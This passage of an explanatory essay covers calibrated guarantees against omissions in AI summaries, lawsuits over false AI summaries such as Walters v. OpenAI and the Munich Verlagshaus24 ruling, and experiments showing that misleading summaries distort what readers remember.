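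A stricter guarantee costs more. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced the written instructions for scoring with marked examples and averaged four sets of scores. Success rates stayed within one percentage point of the target on all seven of their tasks. These are the shares of sentences removed on four of them, again with 80% of the relevant sentences to keep:

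| Task | 5% failures allowed | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General summary of an earnings call | 8% | 15% | 36% |
| Encyclopedia text relevant to a stated interest | 45% | 54% | 77% |
| Evidence for a stated medical outcome | 17% | 61% | 80% |
| Text about a given clause in a confidentiality agreement | 34% | 61% | 94% |

Earnings calls had the worst results of the seven tasks at every failure rate. They were also the only task that required a general summary, while the others involved finding something specific, such as one contract clause. Models apparently find a specified kind of content much more reliably than they judge what matters overall. For authoritative documents, several guarantees on specific content, such as risks or drug allergies, may therefore be more practical than one guarantee for everything important.

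Better scorers should make the summaries shorter. On earnings calls, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked sentences more accurately than the older Gemini model behind the table, with an average precision of 0.61 against 0.52 (1 is perfect, and random ranking would score about 0.1). A simple classifier trained on 150 marked calls also reached about 0.61, so expert marks may help as much as a stronger model. Huang and colleagues do not report how much either would shorten the summaries.

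### Listing the omissions instead

Another approach is to leave the AI summary alone and show the reader what it seems to have left out. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical summaries. Its software shows the reviewer a source sentence if the sentence scores high enough for importance and low enough for coverage by the summary. The target is to miss, on average, no more than 15% of the omissions in a document, and calibration gives 95% confidence that the true average meets this target.

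Across five tasks, the software missed 2% to 10% of omissions on average. For radiology reports and consultations, it showed reviewers less than a third of the source. For the three kinds of long document, it showed 62% to 72%, or 236 of 358 sentences in a typical discharge record. It still missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of the long documents, because a record with dozens of omissions can meet the 15% target even when the software misses several. A guarantee against any missed omission would require showing reviewers even more of the source.

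A small trial suggests that reviewers may not make full use of such lists. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews. They found 50% of the omissions without the software, while they or the software found 79% in the same time when they used it. But when GPT-5 checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without the software. The trial used an earlier version of the software, which caught only 57% of omissions by itself, so a better version might have made more difference.

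### When new documents differ from the samples

The argument about 100 equally likely places fails if the new document is different in kind from the calibration documents. For example, a cutoff calibrated on filings from calm years may not suit a banking crisis, when companies disclose risks that none of those filings contained.

Bedi and colleagues tested this by calibrating on one kind of medical document and applying the result to another. The share of missed omissions stayed within the 15% target in 19 of 20 combinations and reached 15.5% in the other. This is reassuring, but their method normally missed far fewer omissions than the target allowed. The cutoff in the 99-document example has almost no such margin. It succeeds 90% of the time under ideal conditions, so even a modest change in the documents could push it below the target.

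Deliberate changes are a bigger worry, since some companies already draft filings with AI readers in mind. A company that knew how models score sentences could word a warning to score just below the cutoff. Its filing would no longer resemble the calibration samples, but the summary would look normal. Frequent recalibration on recent filings would help, though it would always come after companies had changed their wording.

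### Whose marks define "critical"

The method preserves what the people who marked the samples considered critical, which may not be what a particular reader needs. Kuwahara and colleagues note that a doctor and a hospital administrator may want different parts of the same record. Each could mark the samples and get a separate cutoff, but this would double the marking. Taking the marks from past summaries, as in *OmitEHR*, could reduce the work, but the guarantee would then not cover important content that the earlier writers overlooked.

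Bedi and colleagues show how much the choice of marks can matter. They calibrated on marks by GPT-5, then compared the results with the judgments of two clinicians. For 15 consultations, the software missed 7% of the omissions according to one clinician but 21%, above the 15% target, according to the other. For hospital notes, both clinicians put the figure at about 10%. The samples are small, but the difference is consistent with the clinicians agreeing more closely about what counted as an omission in hospital notes (a kappa of 0.82) than in consultations (0.71).

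Using the same model for marking and scoring is even riskier. If it undervalues caveats in both roles, its scores will match its marks, and the method will pass the test despite this error.

### An average over documents

A 10% failure rate can be concentrated in one kind of filing. Suppose one filing in ten reports something unusual, such as an accounting error, and the model always gives the sentence reporting it a low score. The summaries of all the unusual filings could fail while all the routine ones passed, and the guarantee would still hold. Readers may need good summaries most for these unusual filings.

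Huang and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each group of documents. This requires knowing the groups in advance and having enough marked samples from each. Separate calibration also does not limit how badly a summary fails. In the consultations that Bedi and colleagues studied, the software missed 6% of omissions on average, but in the worst 1% of cases it missed all of them. The count is also not weighted by harm, so losing a penicillin allergy counts the same as losing any other critical sentence.

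The guarantee also averages over the choice of samples. One set of 99 may contain unusually easy documents and produce a cutoff that is too high. In the example, the true failure rate of a cutoff has a standard deviation of about three percentage points and a 6% chance of exceeding 15%. A cautious user could take the fifth smallest cutoff instead of the tenth. That would give about 97% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 10%, but the summaries would be longer.

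### Rewriting the selected sentences

A list of extracted sentences reads badly, so a developer may want a model to turn it into prose, but the guarantee covers only the extracts. Kuwahara and colleagues tried this on earnings calls with a target success rate of 80%, telling the model to retain all the information. The rewritten summaries kept the requested share of critical content less often than the extracts did, but much more often than summaries the model wrote directly from the transcripts, which succeeded only 55% to 70% of the time. Both kinds of summary were about the same length. GPT-4o mini judged which content was kept, so the exact rates are uncertain, but extracting sentences and then rewriting them seems clearly better than asking for a summary in one step.

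Any step added after calibration can cancel the guarantee. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance score and then added the coverage score as a second filter, the share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%. Calibrating both scores together solved the problem. Developers could in principle include rewriting in the calibration too, by using marked samples to check which critical content survives in the final text and choosing the cutoff accordingly. A claim checker would still have to look for errors introduced by the rewriting.

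Sentences copied unchanged can still mislead. One of the five types of fault in Zhang and colleagues' study of misleading extracts is a pronoun that refers to something in a deleted sentence. The guarantee also treats each critical sentence separately. If experts mark five sentences in the invented filing, including the 12% growth and the ended contract, a summary can omit only the contract and still meet the 80% requirement. The guarantee limits omissions in general but does not specifically prevent half-truths.

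Treating a statement and its qualifier as one unit would fix this. Kuwahara and colleagues did something similar with the medical conversations, joining each of the doctor's questions to the patient's answers because the answers made little sense alone. In a filing, the qualifier may be many pages from the figure it applies to, so somebody would first have to find it and link the two.

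## Who is liable for a false AI summary: Walters v. OpenAI and later suits

Even a well-tested summariser will sometimes produce a false summary, and people described in them have begun to sue, mostly for defamation. Defamation law covers false statements that damage somebody's reputation. In the US, a plaintiff must normally prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to a third person and was at least negligent about whether it was true. A public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

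### Why OpenAI won

Walters v. OpenAI began in 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and asked for a summary. The case involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to Dori, a lawyer at Covington, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link and had no information from that period, because the complaint was more recent than its training data. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary containing an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, had embezzled its money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

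Walters sued in a Georgia state court, which refused to dismiss the case at the outset. On 19 May 2025, after the two sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

One ground was that ChatGPT had not communicated a defamatory meaning to Riehl. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The judge applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about mistakes, knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things, and had just learned that it could not open the complaint. Such a reader would not have taken the summary as fact without checking it, and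 Riehl himself did not believe it.

This reasoning depends heavily on who the reader was. A recruiter who had asked ChatGPT about Walters and received the same accusation, without the failed link or any inside knowledge of the foundation, would have had much less reason to doubt it. According to Search Engine Journal, the musician Ashley MacIsaac has sued Google over a summary that falsely tied him to criminal offences, and he alleges that it led to a cancelled concert. If that is right, at least one reader believed the summary and acted on it.

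OpenAI also won on fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not call an expert to dispute this.

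A better-prepared plaintiff might do better on this point. ChatGPT had already responded that it could not open the complaint, and a careful publisher would arguably not let its software summarise a document right after failing to open it. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that a market leader such as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which courts will judge its care.

The judge treated Walters as a public figure, partly because of his large radio audience, so he also had to prove actual malice. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he argued that a company that keeps warning users its statements are unreliable must know it is circulating false information. But knowing that some answers will be wrong is different from knowing that a particular answer is wrong, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about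 this one.

Finally, Walters conceded that the summary had caused him no actual damage, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The decision therefore protects AI companies less than the result suggests. It comes from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and OpenAI would have won even if it had never warned anyone. A year later, Inforrm, a British media law blog, treated the judgment as standing and mentioned no appeal.

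### How an accusation became a court finding

In Walters, the model had no source to summarise. Overstating a real source is probably a more common error. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X, which offers the chatbot Grok, over this kind of error in 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts his two suits as the eighth and ninth in the US over allegedly defamatory AI output.

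The SEC had sued Grybniak and his company Opporty over a sale of crypto tokens that raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. It alleged they had sold the tokens without registering them and misled buyers, for example by exaggerating the number of users and calling the sale "100% SEC compliant". The court ruled for the SEC on registration. It refused Grybniak's request to decide the fraud claims in his favour without a trial, because the facts were in dispute. The parties then settled, and Grybniak agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a permanent injunction without admitting or denying the allegations.

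This is how the answers that Grybniak complains of compare with the SEC's own account of the case:

| Alleged AI wording | The SEC's account | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| According to the SEC, Grybniak "committed securities fraud" | The SEC alleged a fraudulent offering | Supported, as the SEC's position |
| According to "a federal court ruling", he committed securities fraud | The court found that he had sold unregistered securities | Contradiction |
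| He also committed "related violations" | The court found a registration violation | Supported |
| He was "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations" and for deceptive conduct | The SEC alleged both, and he accepted a judgment without admitting or denying them | Overstated |

The second row contains the clearest error. The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, and a federal court ruled against him, but the ruling was about something else. A claim checker that looked for the fraud, the court and the ruling separately could find all three in the source and mark the sentence as supported.

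The last row is harder to judge. The settlement ended in a court judgment against Grybniak under two parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, one of which covers material misstatements. Neither part requires proof of intent, unlike Rule 10b-5, under which the SEC had also sued him. The court therefore imposed legal consequences under a law against misrepresentation, but by agreement and without finding that he had misled anyone. Grybniak's own account is also a little selective, since he calls these provisions "non-fraud" although the SEC classes Section 17(a) among its antifraud provisions.

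The source may have contributed to the mistake. In the passage that the Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the SEC describes the alleged deception at length and then reports that the court granted its motion for "partial summary judgment". The SEC says the ruling concerned registration, but not that the judge had left the fraud allegations undecided. A model or a hurried reader could easily assume that the ruling also covered the fraud described just before it.

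One sentence would have avoided the problem: "The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud, but the court ruled against him only on registration, and he settled without admitting or denying the allegations." The suits were still only allegations when the Volokh Conspiracy described them in mid-2026, and no court had decided whether the answers were defamatory.

### Fair abridgement of an official record

US defamation law already has a standard for summaries of official records. It appears in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an account of the common law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. A person who reports an official action or proceeding has a defence against defamation claims if the report is accurate and complete, or a "fair abridgment" of what happened. States word the rule differently. New York's statute, for example, protects a "fair and true report".

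A fair abridgement doesn't have to be exact in every detail, but it must give readers a substantially correct account. It may not omit or rearrange material in a way that creates a false impression. The usual example is a trial report that includes the damaging testimony but leaves out the evidence in the defendant's favour. Every sentence in such a report could be accurate, so the rule covers defamatory half-truths as well as false claims.

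The defence also separates faithfulness from truth. It protects a newspaper that accurately reports an accusation made in court, even if the accusation turns out to be false, because the public has an interest in knowing what happens in court. If the newspaper changes "the SEC alleged" to "the court found", it loses this protection because it no longer accurately reports what happened.

Google and X might still argue that their answers were substantially true. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a statement is not false for defamation purposes unless it would affect the reader's mind differently from the truth. The companies could say that someone who learns of the penalty, the injunction and the registration ruling will think as badly of Grybniak as someone who reads that a court found fraud. This seems unlikely, because a business partner might well overlook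 a failure to register tokens but refuse to deal with a person whom a court had found liable for fraud.

Of the legal rules on summaries, fair abridgement comes closest to a general faithfulness standard for court judgments. A court compares the report with the record and allows trivial errors but not misleading omissions, without requiring a fixed list of contents. The rule covers reports of official proceedings, so it probably does not apply to a summary of a company's own quarterly filing. Because it is only a defence, nobody has a duty to abridge a judgment fairly unless the unfair version would defame someone.

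### Whose words are they?

A search engine is normally liable for other people's web pages only in limited circumstances. On 28 May 2026, a German court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The case concerned two related publishers, one of which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. When users typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It linked the publishers to two other businesses and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions. One of the cited sources, a law firm's article about a different company, did not mention the publishers.

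Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically and had not adopted it, so it had to act only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. It also argued that informed users could see from the links that the overview summarised other websites, and that they knew to check it.

The court rejected this for several reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words, under headings such as typical signs of the scam and what customers should do. Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party that could influence how it worked. Above all, the overview contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection between the publishers and the dubious businesses. If those statements were not attributed to Google, the publishers would have no one to sue over them.

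The last argument is the strongest, because a website cannot be held responsible for a sentence it never published. The court also distinguished AI summaries from ordinary search, which it regarded as essential to using the internet. It reasoned that people could find information without an AI summary, and that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search unworkable. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) expresses more concern about the consequences, because a search company can drop its overviews in one country, while a chatbot offers little except generated answers.

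Under the ruling, a faithful summary of false reviews can be unlawful in Germany. Google showed the court customer reviews complaining of poor customer service and digital subscriptions that never worked. The court still banned the corresponding statements in the overview, because Google had restated the complaints as facts and could not prove them true. "Some reviewers complain that paid content was not unlocked" might have been safer, because it presents the claim as a complaint. By contrast, the US defence for official records protects an accurate report of a false accusation, but it does not cover anonymous reviews.

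The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious way, which the court said neither overview contained. Yet the overview reproduced in the official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), ends with a warning about a "known scheme" that does this. The grammatical subject is the scheme, not the publishers, so the court may have meant that the overview did not directly say this about them. But the same sentence tells readers to be extremely careful if they deal with Verlagshaus24, and most would surely make the connection.

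Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision has emerged, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* tracker lists the injunction as in force. The court issued it as an interim order, based on the preliminary evidence that urgent proceedings allow.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court treated AI search summaries as information from third-party websites, for which Google supplied only the technical framework, and thought that users understood this (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The two decisions do not directly conflict. The Berlin plaintiff relied on trademark and unfair competition law, so the court had to decide whether a summary was Google's own commercial communication, not whether it had damaged anyone's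 reputation. But the courts disagree about how an ordinary user understands an AI summary. Grünecker, a law firm, finds the Berlin view closer to how AI search works in practice and warns that the Munich approach could encourage companies to restrict too much content.

US courts have said less about whose statement an AI summary is. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for information that somebody else provides, but it is unsettled whether this covers new sentences written by an AI model. The judge in *Walters* did not have to decide that question and assessed OpenAI's care by the standard of a reasonable publisher. For summaries of authoritative documents, the Munich approach is more convincing, at least where the summary departs from its source. The SEC did not write that a court had found Grybniak guilty of fraud, so it makes little sense to treat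 that sentence as information the SEC provided.

### What a warning achieves

AEI, a US think tank, notes that OpenAI's terms of service tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. In AEI's view, the *Walters* outcome encourages AI companies to disclose their products' faults. Eric Goldman's blog draws a broader implication, that there is little point in bringing a defamation claim if such disclaimers are enough to defeat it.

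One of the warnings Riehl received was much more informative than the other. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes appears with every answer, so it could not help him identify which answers were wrong. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the complaint gave him good reason to discard this particular summary, because it showed that the summary had no source. The judge relied on both warnings, so the case does not establish that a general notice alone would be enough.

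Munich Regional Court I accepted that users might know AI output needs checking, but gave this almost no weight because the possibility of disproving a statement does not normally excuse the person who makes it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, since some people read only the front page. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher can be liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. An AI overview is just as self-contained, and the one about Verlagshaus24 gave no sign that it might be unreliable. Google offered more information about the source, but only to users who clicked on a menu icon. The court added that if people had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

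EU prospectus law treats warnings similarly. An issuer must tell investors not to rely on the summary alone, but can still be liable if the summary is misleading.

A US court may soon have to address the effect of AI warnings more fully. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to rely on those statements. On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) declined to dismiss the case and left the effect of the warnings for later, because it was not yet clear how prominent they were, how they were worded, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen them. Google had relied on *Walters*, but the Georgia court decided that case with evidence about what one reader saw and knew. Delaware law also doesn't require proof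 that the reader believed the statement, so part of the *Walters* reasoning doesn't apply.

The three questions Adams raised are sensible to ask of any warning on a summary. A fourth would be whether the warning helps the reader find the error, for instance by stating which parts of the source the summary does not cover. Inforrm observes that as the technology improves and people rely on it more at work, it may become harder to argue that a reasonable user distrusts AI output.

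### Does a complaint create a duty to correct?

The Verlagshaus24 publishers emailed Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, which suggests that the error could be corrected.

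Munich Regional Court I held Google liable without requiring a prior complaint, because it treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google would also have failed a more lenient rule the court considered, which would require it to review an overview only after someone pointed out a possible violation. The court thought Google could at least compare the overview with the linked pages, without contacting their authors, and saw no reason to limit this duty to obvious violations. This was in effect a claim checker that runs on request. It would have caught the link to the dubious businesses but not the restated reviews, because verifying a review requires more than reading it.

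In a more recent German case, a colleague told a doctor in August 2026 that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than an overview, had attributed to him a criminal conviction and a suspension from work that belonged to another former professor. The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). A lawyer's letter in September also failed. A court in Aachen then held Google responsible and banned the statements in urgent proceedings.

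In the US, a complaint matters mainly as evidence of what the company knew. Starbuck says that Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams accepted that these letters could help prove actual malice if they reached the people responsible, and those people could have acted but did not. Grybniak likewise alleges that Google and X kept giving the same answers after he told them about the error. Walters never complained to OpenAI first, so he had no such evidence. But a complaint does not give a company knowledge of every later error. A company that has corrected one answer may not know that its model will phrase the same accusation differently next week.

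The German and US results differ partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. The German courts issued injunctions, which only forbid the company to repeat a statement and do not require proof of negligence. Walters sued for damages, which require proof of fault under US law. A German plaintiff seeking compensation would normally have to prove fault too.

A duty that begins with a complaint is reasonable for AI providers, because they cannot check the truth of every answer in advance. But the person harmed has to learn of the error first, which is harder with a chatbot than with a newspaper because a chatbot's answer may be shown only once, to one user. The doctor in Aachen found out only because a colleague happened to search for his name.

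### Errors that defame nobody

Defamation law protects the people a summary describes, but usually not the people who read it. In the invented filing, a summary that reports 12% revenue growth but omits the ended contract makes the company look better than it is, so the company has no reason to complain. An investor who buys shares because of the summary may lose money, but the summary hasn't damaged the investor's reputation. Similarly, a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy may harm the patient without damaging the patient's reputation.

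Some errors about people also fall outside the law because they are not damaging enough. The other request that Munich Regional Court I rejected concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency. Because this claim would not seriously harm a company's reputation, the publishers had to prove it was false, and they had not. In another example, Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* opens by saying that ChatGPT had falsely described Walters as a plaintiff in the foundation's lawsuit. The article gets the central fact of the case wrong, but being a plaintiff is not disgraceful.

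Misleading implications are also hard to challenge in court. The Munich court held that it can ban a statement made "between the lines" only if it is a factual claim that readers will inevitably infer. Otherwise, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion that somebody might draw. This test protects free speech, but it is hard to meet for half-truths. Most readers of "revenue rose 12%" will expect the underlying business to be growing at about that rate, but that inference is hardly inevitable.

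Readers who lose money could try suing for negligent misrepresentation, which covers false information carelessly supplied to guide another person's business decisions. US courts have been reluctant to allow such claims against publishers. In *Gutter v. Dow Jones* (1986), an investor said he lost money because the *Wall Street Journal* had described some bonds inaccurately. The Ohio Supreme Court held that a newspaper is not liable to its general readership for such a mistake, partly because it would otherwise face claims from an unlimited number of people.

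That reasoning fits a chatbot less well. When an AI model summarises one filing for one paying investor, the reader and purpose are known, much as they are for a financial adviser. The provider would cite its terms of service, and the investor would still have to show that relying on the summary was reasonable when the filing was available.

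## Whether readers go back to the document

A summary can safely leave things out if readers turn to the source whenever a gap or an error matters. The EU rule that a prospectus summary is judged together with the full prospectus rests on a similar assumption, as does AI companies' advice to check important answers. The assumption holds only if people open the source and then notice what the summary got wrong.

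### How often people open the sources

Good data on the first point come from web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. Pew looked at what users did immediately after seeing the results page.

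| Next step | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is approximate. Pew reran the searches in April to collect the summaries, so some users may have seen different ones, and it recorded at most three cited sources for each. Some people who clicked an ordinary result may also have wanted to check the summary. Even if all of them did, users in about nine out of ten visits did not open a page from the results as their next step.

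The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence of the effect of summaries because the two groups of searches already differed. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Many people who search for one word want a particular website and would click a result anyway, while someone who types a full question may need only a sentence in reply.

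Most of these searches also had little at stake, and the typical summary was only 67 words long. An investor with money at risk surely opens a filing more often than 1% of the time. Most institutional investors in the Center for Audit Quality's survey said that they verify AI output, but that could mean checking one revenue figure or rereading the whole filing. Companies that sell AI research tools could measure this much better, since their logs should record how often clients open the cited page.

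### How a wrong summary changes what people remember

An experiment from September 2026 suggests that a summary can change what readers remember of a source they have already seen. A doctor checking an AI note of the previous day's consultation, or an analyst using a summary to recall a filing from last week, may therefore miss errors despite knowing the source.

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) first examined how well AI models summarise a video, then tested how a misleading summary affects people who have watched it. SmarterArticles' blog essay *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the design in detail. The researchers used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

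ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised every clip five times, producing 20 summaries. They were instructed to write a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Each summary contained seven to 21 mistakes.

| Fault | Share of the 20 summaries |
|---|---|
| Left something out | 100% |
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95% |
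| Contained a less important inaccuracy | 90% |
| Contained a critical inaccuracy | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 60% |

On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details. 300 words is plenty for 25 seconds of action, so lack of space cannot be the reason. Software that turns video into input for a model often samples only some of the frames, so the models may never have received a clear view of the collision. Text documents have no close equivalent of this problem. The researchers acknowledge that two clips and one prompt are too few to give a general error rate.

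For the memory test, 331 people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-option questions, including whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa.

Of the participants who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Participants did remember the clip in general, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it took place by day or at night.

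Suppose that every participant either remembered the sign, went along with the summary, or guessed with a 50% chance of being right. If the shares were the same in both groups, the 38.8-point gap between the two figures is the share who went along with the summary. About 28% then remembered the sign and 33% guessed, which reproduces both results (28 + 39 + 16.5 ≈ 83.6 and 28 + 16.5 ≈ 44.8).

Some of the 39% probably never noticed the sign, so they had no true memory to overwrite and it was reasonable for them to believe the only account they had. The accurate summary also reminded people of the right answer, so the gap includes both the help from a good summary and the harm from a bad one. Timing may also have widened the gap. Loftus, Miller and Burns ran a similar experiment in 1978 with slides of an accident and found that misleading information had a larger effect when people received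 it just before the test, as they did here.

The source was a short video that participants could not replay, so the result applies to filings and judgments only by inference. That inference is fairly safe for isolated details that readers do not expect to need, such as whether a company's growth was 12% or 21%, but weaker for a fact that a reader has worked with for hours. The experiment also tested a wrong detail rather than an omission, which was the models' most common fault, so it does not show whether people who read a summary without the collision would begin to forget it.

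Two other experiments used written sources. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) had people read articles and then either read an AI summary or discuss the article with a chatbot. In both formats, the AI was honest with some participants and mixed false points with true ones for others. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, ten on its key points and five on the misinformation (PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*). Misled participants formed false memories, retained less of the article's true content and were less confident about what they did retain (Deccan Herald, *AI doesn't just lie*). One wrong claim in a summary may therefore weaken a reader's grasp of the correct ones. However, the researchers planted the false points, and accidental errors may be less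 believable.

People also learn well from accurate AI summaries. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which readers of AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on factual tests than readers of human-written ones. If AI summaries are easier to absorb, readers may also absorb their errors more easily.

### Labels, reviews and highlighted passages

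The simplest safeguard is to tell readers that a machine wrote the text. Sim, Eiger and Kohno told some participants that an AI model had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference to how many accepted the false detail, and neither did participants' trust in AI or their familiarity with it. Like the general notices on chatbots, the label gave readers no reason to doubt the road sign in particular.

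A more demanding safeguard is to have people look for errors. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. The first account was also text, so this is closer to the situation of someone who reads documents. In a conference abstract on the work, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the researchers report that errors distorted both memory of the incident and perceptions of it. Reviewing the report for errors and watching the body camera footage each gave partial protection.

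The footage study matters most because it tested almost exactly the legal assumption about readers. People who went back to a primary record were misled less than people who did not, but the report still misled them to some extent. They may have missed the relevant moment in the footage, or noticed the conflict and still remembered the report's version later. If they missed the moment, a pointer to it would help.

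Citations and highlighted passages should work better than a general label because they shorten the search, but much depends on whether readers follow them. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports interviews with public defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some considered misleading summaries harder to detect than plainly wrong citations. One said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, often cite real cases for principles that the cases do not contain. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might describe a split among the courts and cite a case that does not support this. The lawyer discovered these errors only by reading the cases, and a real citation makes a wrong summary look more reliable to anyone who does not.

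The small trial by Bedi and colleagues comes closest to testing highlighted passages. Clinicians who were shown the omitted source sentences did not produce more complete summaries, so seeing a missing fact apparently does not guarantee acting on it.

Extra information can even push readers in the wrong direction. *First Impressions* (2026), a paper on AI summaries of product reviews, cites a study by Govers and colleagues in which summaries of social media discussions made polarised threads look balanced. When the researchers also showed the percentage of commenters who agreed, readers conformed more to the majority view.

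Highlighting the source passage also may not reveal that a summary has left out a qualifier. Suppose a summary of the invented filing links "revenue rose 12%" to the sentence that contains the figure. A careful reader clicks the link, sees 12% highlighted and is satisfied. The sentence about the ended contract may be 40 pages away, and no link leads there because the summary does not mention it. The reader is now more confident in a half-truth. To prevent this, a tool would have to link each figure to the passages that qualify it as well as the one that supports it.

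### Judges who must decide on the full record

Judges have stronger reasons than most readers to open the source. They must decide a case on its evidence and the law, and an appeal court may examine how they did so.

Canadian courts have recently had to decide how far judges may rely on AI to read documents for them. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the federal judiciary, issued its first guidelines in 2024. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. The second edition, released on 20 October 2026, is more encouraging of AI use. According to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026), it aims to get judges to use AI in support of justice while keeping to judicial principles. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk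 and inappropriate uses.

Under the new guidelines, judges normally don't have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to disclose help from a law clerk, a legal researcher or translation software. Courts do have to be open about which tools they use and how they evaluate and supervise them. A party may therefore know that a court has approved a summarising tool but not whether the judge used it in their case. This makes the judge's own checking more important, because the people best able to spot a missing fact may not know to look for one.

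Quebec's courts adopted stricter joint guidelines in September 2026, after the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use generative AI to revise or translate their own text, do administrative work and find information within a specified set of sources. They may not use it to analyse or characterise facts, assess evidence or draft reasons.

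Summaries fall between those two lists. Finding every mention of a contract in the record is locating information, but summarising a witness's testimony requires the model to decide which parts matter, which looks much more like characterising facts. On this reading, Quebec's judges could use AI to find evidence but not to summarise it. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026), a legal ethics column published a week after the national guidelines, addresses summaries as a separate issue.

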